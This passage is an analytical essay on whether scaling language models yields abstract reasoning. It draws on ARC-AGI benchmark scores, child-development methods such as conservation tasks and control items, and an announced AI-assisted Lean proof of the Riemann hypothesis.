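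### ARC-AGI scores in late 2026

In December 2024, a preliminary version of o3 scored 88% on ARC at its high-effort setting, and Chollet called this a qualitative shift in what AI could do. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, now calls the original set ARC-AGI-1. It released a harder set of the same kind, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

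Models have nearly solved the first two tests. The table combines scores that ARC Prize listed up to November 20, 2026 with scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's results.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, highest listed score | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
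| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Beger and colleagues cite an average human score of 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

The last two columns differ because of the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other set-up uses an adapter for each company's models, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without its adapter and 99.9% with it.

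The adapter became an issue in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to the official score of GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, three times its score without the change. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Chollet accepted such settings if they were available to every customer and not developed for the test. He wanted the settings and the cost disclosed, because companies are harder to compare when they use different settings.

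The standard set-up is better for ranking models because it treats them alike. The adapter seems fairer for finding out what a model can do, because a model that forgets most of its reasoning after every move is being tested partly on how well it takes notes. Neither score is the model's "real" ability, and a claim that GPT-6.2 Astra solves 70% or 100% of these games is incomplete unless it names the set-up.

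The set-up does not explain most of the progress. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the leading models of spring 2026. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. That rise is as steep as any in the dispute over emergent abilities, but OpenAI changed many things between releases, so it doesn't establish that size was the cause.

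Other results suggest that performance depends on more than model size. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 competition. The winner of the 2025 competition had reached 24% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). In 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, and the best reached 91%. The two leaderboards use different puzzles, so the small model's score is not directly comparable, but it shows that training suited to the task can achieve a good deal without a large model.

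Success on one of these tests is also a poor predictor of success on the next. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's scores followed a similar pattern. Someone who took ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of general abstract reasoning would have expected both models to do much better on ARC-AGI-3's games.

The scores don't show whether models solve the grid puzzles by the rules their designers intended. In preliminary experiments, Beger and colleagues found signs that models had overfitted to the usual number codes for colours in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they did not test the 2026 models. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking events. This looks much more like finding the rule than exploiting colour codes,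 but nobody has yet sorted those rules into intended and unintended ones, as Beger's team did for ConceptARC.

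## What the child studies can and cannot say about scaling

Many claims that scaling will or will not produce abstract reasoning rest on comparisons between successive models, such as OpenAI's on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Such models differ in size, training and how much reasoning they write before they answer.

### Scale, training and reasoning time

Developers now improve models in two ways besides scaling them. In reinforcement learning, a program checks the model's answers, for example by running the code it has written, and adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Developers can also let a finished model write more reasoning before it answers, which changes no weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field long concentrated on learning during training and now gives a growing role to learning while the model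 is in use.

Each of these changes has a rough counterpart in the experiments on children.

| What developers change | How they do it | Nearest counterpart with children |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | More parameters, text or computation for learning to predict text | Testing an older child |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward answers that pass a check | A training study with feedback, such as Gelman's |
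| Reasoning before the answer | Let the finished model write more steps or use tools | Changing the test, for example by giving the child more time |

If a psychologist compared untaught four-year-olds with seven-year-olds who had also had a month of lessons and unlimited time, she could not credit the difference to age. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 has the same flaw, because training methods and time to answer may have changed along with scale. The narrow claim about scaling is that it will, or will not, lead to abstract reasoning while those other two factors stay fixed. Abstract reasoning here means finding a rule that holds when appearances change, and applying it to new cases. A wider claim is that all the current methods together will lead to it. People often give evidence for the wider claim and then state the narrow one.

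### Two arguments

The argument from failure has three premises:

1. Models fail a test, or pass it by shortcuts.
2. The test measures abstract reasoning.
3. The failure does not shrink as models scale.

Its conclusion is that scaling will not be enough. Luo and colleagues came close to making this whole argument in 2026, when they concluded from their filmed conservation tasks that conservation reasoning does not emerge with scale. Melanie Mitchell supports the first premise more than the conclusion. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview recorded in July, she repeated an old saying in AI that hard things are easy for machines and easy things are hard.

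The argument from rising scores also has three:

1. Scores on a test rise with scale.
2. The test measures abstract reasoning.
3. The rise will continue.

The wider claim is that scaling will be enough. *Against LLM reductionism*, a forum post, argues that models suddenly solve new tasks when they have more computation, data or parameters, and that this is hard to explain if they only memorise. Mitchell's interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, was more confident about the future than about any one cause. He expects AI to take over the cutting edge of science and mathematics very soon. He thinks its present handicaps, such as having no body or social life, will soon disappear, though he added that he might be wrong. His forecast is about AI progress in general, so it belongs to the wider claim.

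Both arguments assume that the test measures abstract reasoning. False negatives undermine the argument from failure, and false positives undermine the argument from rising scores. The phrase "or pass it by shortcuts" creates another problem for the argument from failure. If models can pass by shortcuts, the plain score does not measure abstract reasoning, so anyone making the argument must choose a better measure and show that it stays flat as models grow. On ConservationBench, the better measure is the share of pairs a model gets right, which rose with model size in both Qwen families.

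### Testing the premises

Varying the task is the quickest way to check whether a test measures what it should. In a false-belief story, someone puts a toy in a basket and leaves, another person moves it, and the child has to say where the first person will look. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) recounts that Kosinski found GPT-3 did about as well on such stories as nine-year-olds. Ullman then made small changes that left the required inference the same, and the models did much worse. Rising scores on the original stories would therefore have measured something narrower than an understanding of other people's beliefs. But a variation can also add a new difficulty, as Webb and colleagues said of the altered alphabets, and failing it is then weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested.

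Control items are a stricter check. *PotARCin*, a 2026 study that reuses the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, includes a task in which a model sees five new pairs of grids and must say which follow the puzzle's rule. Most of the pairs do not. A model that called every pair invalid would get all five right on 16% of the newly written puzzles, much as Anna passes Piaget's task by always saying "the same". MiniMax M2.5 scored 14% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 19%, so their scores are no evidence that they could tell valid pairs from invalid ones.

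The rest of that study, by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, is about agreement across tasks. Someone who has understood a rule should be able to use it in more than one way. For each of 400 public puzzles, the team asked five models from early 2026 to do five things, each in a fresh session:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- sort valid pairs of grids from invalid ones
- invent a new pair that follows the rule
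- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models scored between 63% and 89% on the ordinary version of the puzzles, but got all five uses right on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, no model got all five right more than 8% of the time.

Some of this drop comes from requiring success at all five uses. But the models did better than they would have if the five were independent, because a puzzle that was easy for one use was usually easy for the others. To test whether different uses reveal more failures than repeated attempts at one use, Beger and colleagues returned to 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had succeeded at all five. Trying each use once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for trying a single use five times. Without the task of inventing a new pair, the figures were nearly the same, at 15.0%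 and 14.4%.

Another of their results is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. When a model had written a correct program for the rule and then made a mistake in another use of it, the mistake matched the program only 21% of the time. The team treats this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a mistake can hardly match a correct program, so the figure would be low for people too. A more useful measure would be how often a model with a correct program makes mistakes in other uses of the rule, compared with people. The team did not run a formal study with volunteers, and most volunteers would fail the programming task because they cannot write programs.

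The rankings are more informative. Kimi K2.5 solved 63% of the ordinary puzzles, against 73% for MiniMax M2.5, but it managed all five uses almost twice as often (39% against 21%). The model with the higher ordinary score did not have the more usable grasp of the rules, which counts against the argument from rising scores.

Psychologists used brief training to test how close a child already was to understanding conservation, and they judged the result by how far the lesson transferred. Transfer is harder to judge in large models, because near and far transfer only make sense if someone knows what the learner has already met. In 2021, Mitchell told Strogatz that AI systems could not transfer their abilities to anything they had not trained on. A program that played an Atari game, for example, had to relearn it if somebody moved the paddle a few pixels. When he asked in 2026 whether that was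 still true, she answered that large language models have already trained on everything, so "they don't have to transfer anything". The forum post's main example of general ability has a related weakness. Google's PaLM model solved about half of a hard set of mathematics problems after Google gave it further training on technical documents. That is a training study, and it is better evidence for the value of the right lessons than for the effect of scale.

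Studies that follow one system over time are relevant to the premises about trends. Hu and Frank tested OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, at ten points during its training. On number analogies, it did better at choosing among listed answers than at producing one, and this advantage appeared early in training. A researcher who only asked the model to produce answers would have concluded that the ability emerged later than it did.

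One comparison of model sizes shows why extrapolating from a trend is risky. In one of its problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Small models slightly preferred the right answer, while larger ones strongly preferred the tempting one. Hagendorff and colleagues, who wrote the problems, had reported in 2023 that such errors emerged in large language models and disappeared in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. Children's conservation scores also dip below chance before they rise. A researcher who saw only the decline would conclude that children get worse with age or that models get worse with size.

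A trend can also stop permanently. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, making a one-layer network wider did not improve its performance, but making it deeper did. Both arguments need a reason to expect the next increase in scale to have the same effect as the last one, and a series of test scores does not provide that reason.

### Frank's and Mitchell's proposals

In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank argued that it was unclear what abstractions lay behind the models' abilities, and that methods from developmental psychology could help to find out. He compared children to an alien intelligence that scientists are meeting for the first time. They cannot ask it directly which concepts it has or assume that it shares theirs. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), which describes classic child experiments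 given to Google's LaMDA, recommends two of these methods in particular. One is to use new materials, so that past experience cannot supply the answer, and the other is to add control conditions that catch simple associations.

Mitchell built on Frank's comparison in a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. Her essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles:

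1. Notice your own tendency to see human qualities in anything that talks fluently.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other explanations.
3. Make new variations of the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Be curious about the mechanism that produces a score.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse failures, and publish negative results.

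She considers the second the most important and illustrates it with Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out the answers to sums. An official study in 1904 found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping.

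Her other example took much longer to resolve. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene, and found that infants tended to choose the puppet from whichever scene included the bouncing. The first group responded with new experiments in 2015. In 2024, a replication by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell admires this kind of exchange and thinks AI research has too little of it.

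The example also shows why some AI researchers are impatient. The dispute took 17 years, and by then any model in a comparable dispute would be long out of date. Mitchell says people tell researchers like her that negative results are not worth publishing because AI improves so fast. This objection applies to particular findings more than to the methods. Repeating an infant study requires recruiting new infants, but anyone with a set of control items can give them to a new model on the day of its release.

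Other critics object to giving models human tests at all. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* covers this view. Millière and Buckner explain that a test designed for people depends on assumptions about how people solve it, so a model's pass may not be evidence of the same ability. This is a good objection to inferring a model's developmental stage from Piaget's two-glasses test. It does not apply to Frank and Mitchell, who want to borrow the methods and not the tests. Mitchell makes the same objection herself.

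Her fifth principle is easier to misuse, because people can use it to excuse any failure. Millière and Buckner point out that a claim about performance limits needs independent support, which researchers rarely provide even for people. They also think that researchers need to intervene inside a model, because behaviour alone cannot settle what it is doing. Mitchell agrees in principle, but calls the stated rules in her ARC studies only a first approximation to an explanation. Strogatz doubts that people will be able to keep explaining these systems as they get bigger. Mitchell replied that wanting to understand is a human drive, which is a reason to try but does not show that people will succeed.

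### Where children and models differ

Psychologists knew from the start that almost all children end up conserving, so when a four-year-old failed, they argued about how the child would come to conserve, not whether humans could. Language models have no equivalent of an adult to compare with. A model's failure could be temporary, like the four-year-old's, or permanent, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Rising scores are also harder to interpret in models, because children's scores rise towards a level that adults have already reached, and models have no such known level. Even in children, growing older was not always enough, since some of the teenagers Lister taught had not conserved weight before her lessons.

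Models of different sizes are also separate systems. Hu and Frank say they do not regard a 7-billion-parameter model as a young child and a 70-billion one as an adult. Language models also need orders of magnitude more data than people to reach similar language abilities, according to the notes for an episode of the podcast Many Minds (2026) in which Frank and the psychologist Gary Lupyan discussed the difference. A child who conserves at six has learned to do so from very little data, so a model that needed far more examples may have learned in another way.

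Piaget's tasks and their answers are in the models' training text, whereas five-year-olds have not read about them. Developers cannot easily remove this material because searches for matching wording miss paraphrases. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse than OpenAI had reported on programming problems that were too old or too recent to be in its training data.

Models are easier to study than children in some ways. Norton's children learned from being tested, and many children change an answer when an adult repeats the question. A model starts each new session with the same weights and no memory of the last one, unless the surrounding software saves notes. Researchers can therefore ask the same question a hundred times, which shows how unreliable a single attempt is. GPT-5.4 managed all five uses on 185 of the ARC puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146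 puzzles were in both groups. This looks like the mixture of strategies that Siegler found in children, but the children he studied were learning between trials and the model was not.

Researchers can also look inside a model, but finding information there does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but this would not mean that the pond had used it for anything.

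In *Babies vs Machines*, an episode of the podcast Complexity, Mitchell adds that engineers know a model's learning algorithm and its data, at least in principle, while researchers who study babies are still working out both. It is mostly the companies that have this advantage. Discussing AI's mathematical results with Strogatz, Mitchell said that outsiders do not know what data the models have trained on.

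### The Riemann hypothesis and the row of coins

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had accepted it. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. Earlier that year, an AI system solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question of Paul Erdős's, by combining two areas of mathematics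 in a new way.

An open problem guards against false positives better than any control item in the conservation studies. The training text cannot contain the answer, because nobody had one, and the checker gives no credit for a plausible style or a lucky guess among three options. Any version of the argument from failure is therefore wrong if it claims that models only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read. Aaronson (2026) makes this point in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a sarcastic reference to a 2021 phrase for language models.

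The proof is much weaker evidence for the narrow claim about scaling. A mathematician produced it with models that had many kinds of training, so it cannot isolate the effect of size. Mitchell raised a related question about the unit distance result when she asked how many wrong paths the new system had tried and how it had recognised the right one. She recalled EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas more or less blindly and produced hundreds of them, mostly junk, leaving a person to pick out the good ones. In Lean, a program can reject bad steps without human help, which makes a long search practical. There is no comparable check for a model that misjudges a row of coins. If automatic checking accounts for much of the success, we should expect slower progress where no such check exists.

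The proof also separates two things that Piaget wanted together, a right answer and a reason the child could give. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this way of working puts technical validity above clarity and understanding. That is a serious complaint about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't suggest that the reasoning was a shortcut, since the justification is complete even if no person can follow it.

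The failures on simple tasks come from a different set of models. The best systems on ConservationBench date from 2025, and those in the *PotARCin* study from early 2026. Some of the best-known examples are older still. GPT-3 gave elaborate and mechanically absurd answers when Webb's team asked how to move gumballs from one bowl to another, a problem Webb said children solve easily. Psyche's *New experiments show that very young children are better at solving creative puzzles than ChatGPT and other AI models* describes an experiment in which children, adults and models had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle with. The teapot was chosen by 85% of children and 95% of adults, while the models chose it in between 8% and 76% of their answers.

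These results are good evidence that a model can do something difficult and fail at something a child finds easy, but poor evidence that the failure will last, which the argument from failure depends on. That argument has a bad record as a forecast, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed within months. But each such reversal involved more than added scale, so the reversals support the wider claim that these failures can be overcome and barely change the case for the narrow claim about scale alone.

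The mismatch also weakens the argument from rising scores. Children conserve the amount of clay before its weight, and its weight before its volume, so a child who passes the volume test can almost certainly pass the other two. Test designers rely on this kind of order when they assume that anyone who solves a very hard problem can solve the easier ones. Models do not follow the children's order. Mitchell asked whether AI's success in mathematics might turn out like Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to similar success in other fields. That comparison looks too pessimistic, because models that write code, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games already have a far wider range than Deep Blue, but they still need to be tested on the coins.
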